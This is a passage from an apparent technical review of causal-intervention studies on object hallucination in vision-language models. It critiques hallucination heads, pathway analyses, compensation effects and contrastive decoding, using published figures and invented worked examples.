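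With written prompts, SpiritLM showed nearly the same pattern as the text-only model it is based on, with strong effects around the subject's name and at the last token. The effects were much weaker and more spread out with spoken prompts. Modica and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the mechanism for recalling facts carries over only partly to speech.

Comparing speech with text has the same difficulty as comparing noise in an image with a changed word. Modica and colleagues report the indirect effect without dividing it by the total effect, so the result for speech could be smaller simply because the noise did less damage. A spoken name may also have more tokens than a written one, in which case restoring a single token brings back less of the name. The researchers say they cannot rule out problems with the matching between speech and text. Dividing the indirect effect by the total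 effect and restoring the whole name at once would help separate these explanations.

### States the model never produces

Noisy images can produce unnatural hidden states, but so can patching between two natural images. If a researcher copies one hidden state from the puppy run into the goat run, that position carries information about a puppy while the others still carry information about a goat. The later layers were never trained on this mixture, so their response may reflect the conflict rather than how they normally use the state.

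Adding vectors can cause the same problem. Deng and colleagues found that a moderate amount worked best. At five times that amount, the text became more similar in meaning to the added concept, but in the last layers the models were much less successful at naming it. Deng and colleagues suspect that the models fell into repetition or incoherent text. A researcher who looked only at the similarity score would have concluded that the stronger intervention worked better.

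Matched photographs reduce the problem because each patched value at least comes from an ordinary image. Copying all the tokens that cover an object avoids mixing parts of two objects, such as a puppy and a goat, but locates the effect less precisely. Researchers can also check that the patched state has a normal length. Li and colleagues rescale their injected outputs for this reason, but a vector of normal length can still point in an unusual direction.

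Another check is to ask the model about something the patch should not affect. If copying a state from a plain picture stops the model from reporting a cup that is not in the kitchen, the model should still recognise the sink. If it now misses the sink as well, the patch may have damaged its ability to recognise objects in general.

A sham patch tests the effect of mixing two runs more directly. The researcher copies the same hidden state from another kitchen photograph that also produces the false "yes". In the earlier example, replacing the hidden state with the plain picture's value lowered the "yes" minus "no" logit difference from +1.0 to −1.5, a drop of 2.5. If the state from another kitchen lowered it to −0.8, a drop of 1.8, most of the apparent effect would come from mixing two photographs, leaving only 0.7 to attribute to the difference between a kitchen and a plain background.

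## Attention heads and pathways linked to object hallucination

Li and colleagues traced how LLaVA recognises a cup that is in the picture. To find out why a model reports a cup that isn't there, researchers have to use a measure of the error itself as the outcome, such as the probability of a hallucinated word or a wrong "yes". Several studies have used this approach to look for the attention heads and layers responsible, but they disagree about which ones they are.

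### Heads that make a false word more likely

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Modular Attribution*, had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 1,500 MS COCO photographs in detail. They then set the output of one component at a time to zero and measured

influence = average over hallucinated words of [P(word | full model) − P(word | model without the component)]

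If the full model gives "cup" a probability of 0.30 at some point in a caption and the reduced model gives it 0.25, the influence on that word is 0.05. Both runs use the same image, prompt and caption up to that word.

On average, removing a layer's attention module had 3.5 times as much influence as removing its MLP, although the attention modules have half as many parameters. Yang and colleagues suggest that attention captures the relationships between tokens, while MLPs mainly process attention's output. Their explanation may be right, but the comparison includes only hallucinated words. If attention matters just as much for correct words, the factor of 3.5 reflects how the model names objects in general and isn't specific to hallucination.

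For single heads, they did compare the two kinds of word:

contrastive influence = influence on hallucinated words − influence on correct object words

A head that raises both kinds of word equally scores zero. They call the 20 heads with the highest scores, out of 1,024, hallucination heads, and found most of them in the middle and later layers. Applying their correction to the 20 heads with the highest plain influence, without the subtraction, reduced the share of captions with a hallucination from 51.8% to 41.8%. Applying it to the 20 heads with the highest contrastive scores reduced the share to 29.6%.

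Comparing the effect of removing a head on hallucinated and correct words is observational, even though the removal itself is an intervention. Hallucinated objects tend to appear late in a caption, so a head that simply matters more for later words would also score highly. There is also more text to attend to late in a caption, which may partly explain why the hallucination heads favour text. These heads gave 4.75 times as much attention to the question and caption as to the image, while the lowest-scoring heads divided their attention more evenly.

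Yang and colleagues think LLaVA inherited this preference from Vicuna-7B, the text-only model it is built on. On the same captions, the top hallucination head's attention pattern had a similarity of 0.84 to the pattern in Vicuna, compared with 0.63 for the lowest-scoring head. However, a head that attends mainly to text would probably resemble its text-only version whether or not it caused hallucinations. Yang and colleagues also found heads that attend mainly to text but are only weakly linked to hallucination.

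The intervention is better evidence. During captioning, it deletes a hallucination head's attention to text whenever that attention exceeds 0.4. This lowered CHAIRi from 13.3% to 8.0%, the basis for the paper's main reported result, a reduction of up to 1.7 times. Reducing text attention in random heads helped much less, and increasing the hallucination heads' attention to the image had no effect. In a separate test, fine-tuning 30 hallucination heads lowered the share of captions with a hallucination to 35.0%, while fine-tuning 30 random heads left it at 54.4%.

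A model can also hallucinate less by naming fewer objects. In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) selected 32 heads in the same model and combined fine-tuning with a correction during captioning. On 400 new photographs, the share of captions with a hallucination fell from 37.0% to 23.0%, but the share of real objects mentioned also fell, from 78% to 70%.

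The benefit was smaller in the larger and newer models that Yang and colleagues tested. The share of captions with a hallucination fell from 28.4% to 22.6% in Llama-3.2-Vision-11B and from 23.2% to 20.4% in LLaVA-1.6-34B. They also counted 42 prominent hallucination heads in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA but only 10 in the 34-billion-parameter one. A head counted as prominent if it scored at least a quarter as high as the model's top head, so one unusually strong head would be enough to lower the count.

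### Heads that copy a false number from the prompt

Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, studied errors that begin with a false statement by the user. They kept photographs whose objects a model counted correctly, then asked it to describe a larger number, such as four waterlilies when there were three. With more than four objects, the models often accepted the false number 80% to 90% of the time. When the number in the prompt was even further above the true count, one model described fifty-nine cats in a photograph of nine.

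To find the heads involved, the researchers replaced each head's output at every position with its average over all positions in the same run. This removes the head's token-specific contribution. They ranked the heads by how often the replacement changed the answer from the prompted number to the true one, then replaced the top three together in Qwen2-VL-7B and the top ten together in each of the other models. As a control, they replaced the same number of random heads from the same layers. All results are percentages of answers.

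| Model | Prompted number, no change | Prompted number, random heads | Prompted number, selected heads | True number, no change → selected heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 42.6 | 37.8 | 1.4 | 45.7 → 77.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 56.5 | 54.6 | 3.2 | 37.7 → 70.7 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 64.1 | 58.3 | 10.2 | 30.5 → 70.9 |

This is strong evidence that the selected heads help carry the false number into the answer. Accuracy on ordinary counting questions stayed about the same or improved slightly. Rudman and colleagues had selected the heads using counting, so colours provided a separate test, and the same heads mattered there too. The share of answers that matched a false colour fell from 99% to 5% in LLaVA-OneVision, from 80% to 20% in Qwen2-VL and from 85% to 45% in Janus-Pro.

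Using a head's average output as the replacement complicates the result. An image takes up several hundred positions, so the average mostly reflects the image, and the replacement puts this image-heavy value at every text position. This can't fully explain the result, because the random heads received the same treatment. But replacing more heads can cause damage. In Qwen2-VL, replacing the top three heads corrected 67% of the errors, while replacing the top ten corrected only 3%.

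Many of these heads are in the first layer, including seven of the top ten in LLaVA-OneVision and five of the top ten in Qwen2-VL. These two models process images differently but share a language model, Qwen2. They also share five of their top ten heads, including the top two. This overlap is better evidence of inheritance from Qwen2 than similar attention patterns would be, because the heads were identified by their effects in two separately trained VLMs.

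These heads seem to have little effect on how the models answer ordinary object questions. After the replacement, accuracy on POPE was unchanged in LLaVA-OneVision and one point higher in the other two models. The heads that make a model repeat a number from the prompt are therefore not necessarily the ones that make it report objects missing from the image.

### Two pathways in five models

To find the source of errors on those ordinary questions, Liu and colleagues asked five models 1,000 adversarial POPE questions each. They used the restoration procedure described earlier, adding noise to the visual tokens and then restoring the clean output of one attention module or one MLP at a time. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the tokens and reduced accuracy to about 50%. Their outcome measure was the logit for the correct answer minus the logit for the incorrect one, which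 is "no" minus "yes" for a question about an absent cup.

They then divided the questions by whether the model had originally answered correctly, and compared each component's recovery between the two groups. They kept components for which the difference was statistically significant and larger than 0.3 standard deviations. They call the components with higher recovery on correct answers the visual grounding pathway, and those with higher recovery on wrong answers the hallucination pathway.

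| Model | Grounding components | Hallucination components |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 14 | 12 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 18 | 30 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 11 | 20 |
| InternVL3-8B | 21 | 6 |
| InternVL3-14B | 29 | 16 |

Components are grouped into a "pathway" based only on this comparison of recoveries. A component can therefore qualify without being connected to the others, even though the term suggests that they pass information to one another.

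The choice of groups also causes a problem if all the questions concern absent objects, as Liu and colleagues' description implies. Every wrong answer is then a "yes" and every correct one is a "no". A component that contributes more whenever the model says "yes" would end up in the hallucination pathway, even if it contributed just as much when the model correctly said "yes" about a real cup. The analysis lacks a comparison with correct "yes" answers.

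The error rates make it unclear whether the groups were limited to absent objects. LLaVA-1.6 was wrong on 13.4% of these questions. In a later test on other questions from the same benchmark, it gave a false "yes" for 5.0% of absent objects, while its error rate on all questions, including those about present objects, was 11.5%. In all five models, the error rate on the first set of questions is closer to the later test's overall error rate than to its false "yes" rate. The "hallucinating" group may therefore include present objects that the model missed, and for LLaVA-1.6 these would be most of the errors.

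### Redundant, connected or opposed

Liu and colleagues next restored all the components of a pathway at once and compared the joint effect with the separate ones:

ratio = size of the joint effect ÷ sum of the sizes of the separate effects

The ratio ranged from 0.07 to 0.69 across models, pathways and groups, and averaged 0.32. They conclude that the components are strongly redundant, meaning several carry the same information, so restoring one copy makes the others less useful.

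A ratio below 1 can also arise in two other ways. In this invented example, all three networks have a ratio of 0.5:

| Network | Restore A | Restore B | Restore both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B carry copies of the same signal | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| A passes its signal on to B | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| A and B act independently in opposite directions | +3 | −1 | +2 |

In the second network, restoring A also restores B, so the sum counts the same effect twice. In the third, the effects add up, but the formula drops the minus sign and compares the joint effect of 2 with a total of 4.

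Opposite effects were common in the real data. When the models answered correctly, between 17% and 39% of the separate effects in the grounding pathway were not positive. The average of 0.32 therefore can't show how much of the overlap is redundancy. Damaging A in a clean run would help distinguish the first two networks, because the answer should stay the same if B has its own copy but not if B depends on A. Adding up the separate effects with their signs would remove the problem in the third network.

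### When the clean run is wrong

Restoring a grounding component usually moved the score towards the correct answer when the model had answered correctly, and towards the wrong answer when it had answered wrongly. Liu and colleagues call this a polarity flip. They measured it on 400 questions per model, so if the error rates were similar, each model answered only about 50 to 65 of them wrongly. The table shows one component's average effect on the logit difference (correct minus incorrect), first for questions answered correctly and then for those answered wrongly.

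| Model | Grounding component | Hallucination component |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +1.59 → −1.08 | −0.53 → +0.01 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | +0.51 → −0.31 | −0.01 → +0.22 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | +0.13 → −0.07 | −0.05 → +0.06 |
| InternVL3-8B | +0.83 → −0.31 | −0.09 → −0.16 |
| InternVL3-14B | +0.67 → −0.28 | −0.46 → +0.09 |

To see where the flip comes from, consider two invented kitchen photographs without a cup. The model correctly answers "no" for the first and wrongly answers "yes" for the second. The scores are "no" minus "yes":

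| | First photograph | Second photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run | +2.0 | −1.0 |
| Noisy run | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Noisy run with one component restored | +0.6 | −0.3 |
| Indirect effect | +0.6 | −0.3 |
| Recovery | 30% | 30% |

The component does the same thing both times, which is to move the noisy run 30% of the way back to the clean one. For the second photograph, the clean run is itself wrong, so moving towards it means moving towards the error. In general,

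indirect effect = recovery × (clean score − noisy score)

and the part in brackets is negative whenever the clean run favours the wrong answer more than the noisy run does. The whole change of sign could therefore follow from the set-up, without any change in what the component does. Its size is hard to interpret too. Grounding effects are smaller on wrong answers in all five models, but the models may also be less confident when they are wrong, and the published averages are not divided by the total effect.

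Liu and colleagues recognise that restoring a component pulls the run towards the clean answer, which is wrong on these questions. But they go on to conclude that visual evidence is neither missing nor weak in these cases, and that the grounding components have instead fallen in line with the model's "non-visual output". This doesn't follow. The question is identical in the clean and noisy runs, so a component's output can differ between them only because the visual tokens differ. If restoring it makes a false "yes" more likely, the "yes" depends at least partly on the image. (The noise might also have suppressed a language prior by making the picture look empty, in which case restoring the component would let the prior act again.)

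On wrong answers, the grounding components support the error, and in four of the five models the hallucination components slightly favour the correct answer. This counts against a simple account of hallucination in which the grounding components keep supporting the correct answer but the hallucination pathway outweighs them. The grounding components seem to support whichever answer the model gives, while the hallucination components mostly oppose it. In a separate analysis of each layer's contribution, the layers in the hallucination pathway also raised the score of the correct answer when the model answered wrongly, in all five models.

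To test whether the grounding components really change role, researchers could first report recovery instead of the raw effect. If recovery is 30% on both correct and wrong answers, the role has not changed. They could then use probes, as Veikherman and colleagues did, to sort the wrong answers by whether the visual tokens show that the cup is absent. Components that merely pass on what they receive should push towards "yes" mainly when the visual tokens are already misleading, whereas components redirected by a language prior should do so even when the visual tokens are right.

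Researchers can also avoid the wrong clean run by inserting values from a picture that the model gets right into the run that produces the false "yes", as in the earlier exchange between the plain picture and the kitchen. *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) works in the same direction for cases where the text contradicts the image, copying each head's value from a clean run into the run with the contradiction. It identifies some heads that drive the hallucination and others that counteract it.

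### Suppressing the hallucination pathway

Liu and colleagues also intervened on ordinary runs without noise. They multiplied the output of the hallucination components by 0.25 in Qwen3-VL and by 0.5 in the other models. In LLaVA-1.6, they scaled down only the ten strongest of the 30 components, because suppressing all of them lowered accuracy by nine points. They report that false "yes" answers fell by 40% to 76%, while accuracy fell by at most two points.

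The table adds the share of present objects that the models missed, calculated from the published accuracies and false "yes" rates, assuming half the questions concern present objects. All figures are percentages.

| Model | False "yes" about absent objects | Present objects missed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.4 → 4.0 | 15.2 → 21.6 | 88.2 → 87.2 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 5.0 → 3.0 | 18.0 → 20.0 | 88.5 → 88.5 |
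| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 18.4 → 4.4 | 12.0 → 26.4 | 84.8 → 84.6 |
| InternVL3-8B | 15.6 → 5.6 | 7.6 → 21.6 | 88.4 → 86.4 |
| InternVL3-14B | 15.5 → 9.0 | 8.5 → 15.5 | 88.0 → 87.8 |

In every model, the share of missed objects rose by at least as many points as the false "yes" rate fell. Accuracy stayed nearly the same because one kind of error replaced the other. Suppression led to more "no" answers, but these figures provide no evidence that it helped the models distinguish absent objects from present ones.

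For LLaVA-1.6, about 200 of the 400 test questions are about absent objects, and the 40% reduction is a drop from 10 false "yes" answers to 6. Accuracy did not change, so the model must also have missed about four more objects that were present. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Suppressing only the three or five strongest components raised the number of false "yes" answers from 10 to 13, which would not be expected if these components drive hallucination.

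(The percentages for Qwen3-VL, Llama-3.2-Vision and InternVL3-8B don't correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 400 questions, but they do fit 500. That would be the full set, including the 100 questions used to choose the settings, although Liu and colleagues state that they tested on the other 400.)

In a control on three of the models, suppressing the same number of randomly chosen components raised the false "yes" rate by 1.1 points in Qwen3-VL, 7.2 in Llama-3.2-Vision and 0.7 in InternVL3-8B. The reduction therefore depends on which components are suppressed. But the control doesn't show that the selected components are specific to hallucination, since suppressing components that generally favour "yes" would give the same result.

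Liu and colleagues noticed this kind of trade-off in a rival method, which adds a fixed direction to the output of selected heads. They rejected its strongest setting for InternVL3-8B as an over-correction towards "no", because the model then recognised only 78% of the objects that were present. With their own suppression method, the same model also recognises about 78%, though on a different set of questions.

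The argument against a shared "yes" bias is that silencing the grounding pathway had a different effect, reducing accuracy to 50% or 51% in all five models. But in Qwen3-VL and InternVL3-14B, this pathway includes the first layer's MLP, and a model may not work at all without it. The result shows that the models need these components, but it leaves open whether the other components produce hallucinations or just "yes" answers.

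### Transfer to relations and attributes

Liu and colleagues applied the suppression to AMBER without changing any settings. The table shows the change in false "yes" answers in percentage points, with a dash for changes of less than one point.

| Model | Existence | Relations | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −2.2 | −16.5 | – |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | −3.0 | −2.3 | +1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | −10.8 | −6.5 | −9.5 |
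| InternVL3-8B | −3.4 | −15.8 | −8.6 |
| InternVL3-14B | – | +1.0 | −1.5 |

The error rate on relations fell substantially in three models, by 36% to 47% of its original value. The error rate on attributes fell substantially in only two, by 17% and 23%. Liu and colleagues infer that the same components contribute to object and relation errors, while attribute errors come partly from other sources, perhaps imprecise visual features.

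The correct answer to every AMBER question in this test was "no", so a model that answers "no" more often automatically scores higher. This could explain the gains on relations even if no components are shared. But a uniform shift towards "no" should also have helped with attributes, unless the models were more confident in their false answers there. The difference between the two columns is some evidence for the selective account, but testing it properly would require questions whose correct answer is "yes".

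### Different questions, different paths

The form of the question may also determine which components matter. Qian and colleagues tested this by blocking attention to the image from one part of the text at a time. Blocking it from the output text lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on adversarial POPE questions only from 80.9% to 79.7%, but raised CHAIRi in its captions from 14.6% to 32.4%. In Qwen-VL-Chat, POPE accuracy hardly changed, while CHAIRi rose from 13.5% to 48.0%. Blocking attention to the image from the input text instead reduced both models' POPE accuracy to about 50%.

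One study concludes that yes/no answers depend on image information that first passes through the question, while captioning also requires the output words to attend to the image directly. The claim about captioning is well supported, since captions became much worse when this direct attention was blocked.

The first half depends on whether the masking treats the last position of the prompt, where the model computes the first word of its answer, as input or output. If it counts as input, blocking the output can't affect a one-word answer, and blocking the input cuts the answer off from the image completely, so both POPE results would follow from the architecture. If it counts as output, the results are informative, because the answer survives when that position can't attend to the image but not when the question can't.

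Qian and colleagues also ranked heads by how much adding each head's output to the hidden state in its layer raised the probability of correct answers compared with wrong ones. In LLaVA-1.5, the rankings from two versions of POPE had a correlation of 0.82. When they used similar multiple-choice questions about the same images, the correlation with the yes/no ranking was only 0.12. Part of this drop is expected because the score measures support for particular words, and a head that promotes "yes" need not promote the letter B.

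In their tests of existing methods, the correction by Yang and colleagues lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with a hallucination from 52.2% to 33.2%, close to the original result. It also raised accuracy on adversarial multiple-choice questions from 64.4% to 68.1%, but accuracy on adversarial yes/no questions was 80.9% with and without it. Heads that strongly affect hallucination in captions can therefore have no measurable effect on accuracy for yes/no questions such as "Is there a cup?"

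Qian and colleagues' method selects separate heads for each format, doubles the output of the helpful ones and removes the harmful ones. It lowered the hallucination rate in captions to 26.6% and raised accuracy on adversarial yes/no questions to 82.8%.

### Do the studies find the same components?

| Study | Error | Unit | Where the components are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | false objects in captions | single heads | middle and later layers |
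| Rudman and colleagues | false numbers taken from the prompt | single heads | many in the first layer, others in the middle |
| Liu and colleagues | wrong answers to yes/no questions | whole attention modules and MLPs | early layers and both ends of the network |

The studies identify different locations, but they also differ in the errors, models and interventions they use. Yang and colleagues set outputs to zero, Rudman and colleagues average them, and Liu and colleagues restore them after adding noise. Removing a head can also understate its role if later layers compensate for the loss.

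Two studies also report different but compatible results on MLPs. Yang and colleagues found that attention mattered much more than MLPs, while MLPs make up 21 of the 30 strongest components that Liu and colleagues list for their five models. The first study measures the size of an effect, and the second measures how much it differs between correct and wrong answers. An MLP could have a small effect that differs a lot between the two groups.

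Liu and colleagues also claim that their two pathways have a similar layout in every model, with grounding components in the middle and later layers. Their evidence is a statistical test that found no significant difference between pairs of models, but with only 26 to 48 components in each, the test could easily miss a real difference. Correlations between the layer-by-layer profiles ranged from −0.33 to +0.24, and the two InternVL3 models were no more alike than unrelated ones.

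A whole layer or even a single head may be too large a unit to give a consistent answer. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating* (2026) estimates the effects of separate routes within each head, since one head can pass on both image and text information. Agreement between methods can already be checked more directly in LLaVA-1.5-7B, because Yang and colleagues, Qian and colleagues, and Sandhu and colleagues all selected hallucination heads for captioning in that model. If the three methods find the same cause, their lists of heads should overlap far more than expected by chance.

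## What an effect on hallucination shows about its cause

Suppose a researcher switches off one attention head and a VLM stops wrongly reporting a cup in the kitchen photograph. Researchers usually conclude that the head caused the error, and those who study VLMs often reason this way about whatever they changed. In *Hallucination-Aware Intermediate Representation Edit in Large Vision-Language Models*, for example, Suo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a small network to edit a VLM's attention outputs. They describe the method as isolating the hallucination-related components, and support it with the resulting drop in hallucinations.

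Such an experiment does show that the change reduced hallucinations on the images tested. Getting from there to the cause takes three further assumptions:

- The rest of the network does not compensate for the change.
- Fewer hallucinations mean that the model uses the image better.
- The error arises at the place where the intervention works.

### When other components compensate

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, tested what happens after a component is removed from a text-only model with 7 billion parameters. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt, they replaced the output of one attention module or one MLP at the last token with its output on 15 other prompts. They measured the logit of the intact model's most likely next word, relative to the average logit over the vocabulary.

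The treatment here is the component's own output. Its total effect includes any changes it causes in the rest of the network, while its direct effect is the effect when everything else keeps its values from the ordinary run.

For most prompts and layers, McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because the damage should spread to later layers. In one example, they removed the output of attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed more to the answer than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading word, also lowered it less after a removal.

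In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. The direct effect of the removed attention layer best predicted the response at layer 23 of 32, where it accounted for 92% of the variation. The model had these backups even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off parts of a network at random during training. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout causes such backups.

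A toy model from the same paper shows how little a zero total effect can tell us. The output is y = x + f(x, u), where u is the input and the component x normally equals u. There are two versions of f:

- Erasure: f = −x, so y is always 0.
- Self-repair: f = 0 while x equals u, and f = u otherwise, so y is always u.

In both the erasure and self-repair versions, setting x to 0 leaves y unchanged, and the direct effect is −u when f is held at its ordinary value. But the component never influences the output with erasure, while it normally produces the entire output with self-repair.

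The same thing can happen with a false "yes". In this invented example, head B is a backup that becomes active only when head A is missing. The columns show what each part adds to the "yes" minus "no" logit difference for the cup:

| Run | Head A | Head B | Everything else | "yes" minus "no" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | +3.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 | +1.0 | yes |
| A removed | 0.0 | +3.0 | −2.0 | +1.0 | yes |
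| B removed | +3.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 | +1.0 | yes |
| Both removed | 0.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 | no |

Removing either head alone changes nothing, but removing both eliminates the error. A researcher who tested one head at a time would conclude that neither matters, and one who tested only the pair might conclude that both contribute to the error in the ordinary run. The direct effects show that only A does. With everything else held at its ordinary value, removing A lowers the score by 3.0 and removing B leaves it unchanged.

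Partial compensation can also hide a cause. If B restored 70% of what A contributed, removing A would lower the score from +1.0 to +0.1, and the model would still answer "yes".

Compensation usually makes effects look too small, so it casts much more doubt on the claim that a component plays no part in hallucination than on the finding that removing one reduces hallucination. It also rarely hides the whole effect, since some remains even at 70% compensation. This is a good defence of positive results but not of rankings, because a head with an effective backup can rank below a weaker head without one. McGrath and colleagues studied whole layers of a text-only model recalling true facts, so how strongly VLMs compensate when they hallucinate is a separate question.

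### What joint interventions add

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and there are about 10^19 ways to choose 14 of them, too many to test. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, avoid testing each combination by replacing each component partially. A weight between 0 and 1 mixes the component's ordinary output with its output on an altered prompt. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights at once to maximize the joint effect, while a growing penalty pushes each weight towards 0 or 1 and keeps the selected set small.

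They tested this on text-only models, mostly with measures of gender bias like the one Vig and colleagues used. In GPT-2 small, the joint effect of a pair of heads was sometimes larger and sometimes smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Vig and colleagues had found that the joint effect of many heads was close to the sum of their separate effects. The two results are compatible if the deviations of different pairs partly cancel.

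The table compares three ways of choosing heads on WinoBias, a set of sentences about occupations. The numbers are proportional changes in the bias measure, where 0 means no effect.

| Model | Share of heads replaced | Best of 1,000 random sets | Heads with the largest separate effects | Heads chosen jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 10% | 0.080 | 0.108 | 0.109 |
| GPT-2 XL | 10% | 0.221 | 0.523 | 0.546 |
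| Qwen3-1.7B | 10% | 0.064 | 0.089 | 0.090 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10% | 0.322 | 0.279 | 0.752 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40% | 0.351 | 0.415 | 2.747 |

For the first three models, testing one head at a time was nearly good enough. It failed badly in Llama-3.2-1B, where the 10% of heads with the largest separate effects did worse than the best random set. But on another dataset, WinoGender, joint selection did worse, scoring 0.366 for 10% of Llama's heads, compared with 0.450 for the heads with the largest separate effects. Adding the heads with the next-largest separate effects lowered the score, to 0.366 at 40%, so heads that look useful separately can weaken each other's effects when combined.

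Yan and colleagues define their search as maximising the average effect on a given dataset and report that same average, so part of a large joint effect may come from fitting those particular prompts. A joint search for hallucination heads would have the same problem unless researchers scored the chosen set on new photographs. The search would also select both heads in the invented example without showing that only A produces the error in an ordinary run.

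### Fewer hallucinations without better use of the image

A model can hallucinate less simply by writing shorter captions. Suppose a kitchen photograph contains six labelled objects, and a caption mentions a kettle, a sink, a coffee machine, a worktop, a window and a cup. Only the cup is absent from the photograph, so CHAIRi is one in six, or 17%. If an intervention makes the model stop after the worktop, CHAIRi drops to zero, even though the model is no better at recognising that there is no cup. Coverage, the share of real objects mentioned, also drops, from five in six to four in six.

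Some of the earlier results have this weakness. Pasting a rabbit into photographs lowered coverage as well as hallucination, and Owl shortened captions by up to a tenth. The equivalent problem in yes/no tests is a general shift towards "no", which reduces false "yes" answers whatever their cause.

A shift in the opposite direction, towards "yes", can also raise a benchmark score. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* attributes the success of contrastive decoding on POPE partly to such a shift. The method subtracts the model's scores for a noisy image from its scores for the clear one, on the assumption that noise makes hallucinated answers more likely. But LLaVA-1.5-7B mostly answered "no" to noisy images. On MS COCO questions with random absent objects, it answered "yes" 39.2% of the time with the clear image and 28.2% with the noisy one. Subtracting the noisy image's scores therefore pushes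 the answer towards "yes".

The next table shows how this changed the errors when the model always gave its most likely answer. All figures are percentages. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracies and "yes" shares. The "tie-break" is a sham method that answers "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close.

| Questions | Method | Accuracy | "Yes" answers | Present objects missed | False "yes" about absent objects |
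|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS COCO, random | None | 87.1 | 39.2 | 23.7 | 2.1 |
| MS COCO, random | Visual contrastive decoding | 88.6 | 46.4 | 15.0 | 7.8 |
| MS COCO, random | Tie-break | 89.6 | 44.2 | 16.2 | 4.6 |
| GQA, adversarial | None | 80.9 | 54.0 | 15.1 | 23.1 |
| GQA, adversarial | Visual contrastive decoding | 78.0 | 63.3 | 8.7 | 35.3 |

Contrastive decoding increased object hallucination in both cases. Accuracy rose on MS COCO only because the model had been answering "no" too often and now recognised more of the objects that were there. On GQA, where it already said "yes" too often, accuracy fell. The tie-break uses no information about hallucination and still beat contrastive decoding on MS COCO. Adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt raised LLaVA-1.5-13B's accuracy on the same type of question from 86.7% to 90.2%, while contrastive decoding raised it to 89.2%.

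Another part of the published gains comes from using random sampling as the baseline. If the right answer is "no" and a model gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, sampling produces the wrong answer about one time in eleven. The one-tenth cut-off in contrastive decoding removes "yes", so the model always answers correctly. On adversarial GQA questions, the cut-off alone raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 75.1% to 76.3%, and the full method raised it to 76.4%.

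### Does the correction know which answers are wrong?

A sham method can match a real method's score without working the same way, since the two could correct different questions. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked at the individual questions in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*. They ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on 9,000 POPE questions about MS COCO images and recorded how far each method moved the "yes" minus "no" logit difference. They compared about 260 false "yes" answers with 3,453 correct ones.

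They tested visual contrastive decoding and two related methods. Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) puts a misleading instruction in the prompt instead of adding noise to the image, and self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the visual tokens that seem least important. A useful correction should make false "yes" answers less likely without affecting correct ones. In the table, the AUC is the probability that a method moves a random false "yes" further from "yes" than a random correct one, so 0.5 is chance.

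| Method | Average shift, false "yes" | Average shift, correct "yes" | AUC | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy with the method's average shift on every question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual contrastive decoding | +3.32 | +3.60 | 0.52 | 85.0 | 86.5 |
| ICD | −0.17 | −0.06 | 0.64 | 85.0 | 84.9 |
| SID | +1.61 | +3.11 | 0.69 | 85.9 | 86.4 |

Visual contrastive decoding moved 96.5% of the false "yes" answers further towards "yes". Accuracy improved when its separate shifts were replaced with their average, which contains no information about any particular image. The best constant shift, +0.84, gave 86.9% accuracy, compared with 85.5% for the unmodified model. To check that their test could detect a selective correction, Bendre and colleagues built such a correction from a probe that estimates whether the object is present, with an AUC of about 0.89.

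This is strong evidence that visual contrastive decoding does not correct selectively in this model. The conclusion that none of the three methods carries useful information is less well supported. SID raised correct answers by 1.5 more than false ones, and its AUC is clearly above chance. Bendre and colleagues dismiss this evidence partly because whether an answer was hallucinated explains less than 3% of the variation in SID's shifts. But only 7% of the "yes" answers were false, and with groups this unequal, even a gap of one standard deviation between correct and false answers would explain only about 6%.

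The comparison with a constant is also uneven, because they tuned a constant for the unmodified model and not for SID. A fairer test would add the best constant to both and see which is more accurate. (SID might still gain nothing if its shifts merely magnify the confidence that the model already has.)

Captions gave a similar result. In all three models tested, greedy decoding produced fewer captions with a hallucination than any of the contrastive methods. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the rate was 50.0% with greedy decoding, 57.4% with sampling and 57.2% with visual contrastive decoding. When Bendre and colleagues replaced the contrastive adjustment with random noise of similar size, the rate was 51.4%. The contrastive rate is 5.8 points higher than that, which suggests that the adjustment has some structure that makes captions worse. Bendre and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that the adjustment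 behaves like noise, but in that case the two rates should have been about the same.

### Measures that separate the explanations

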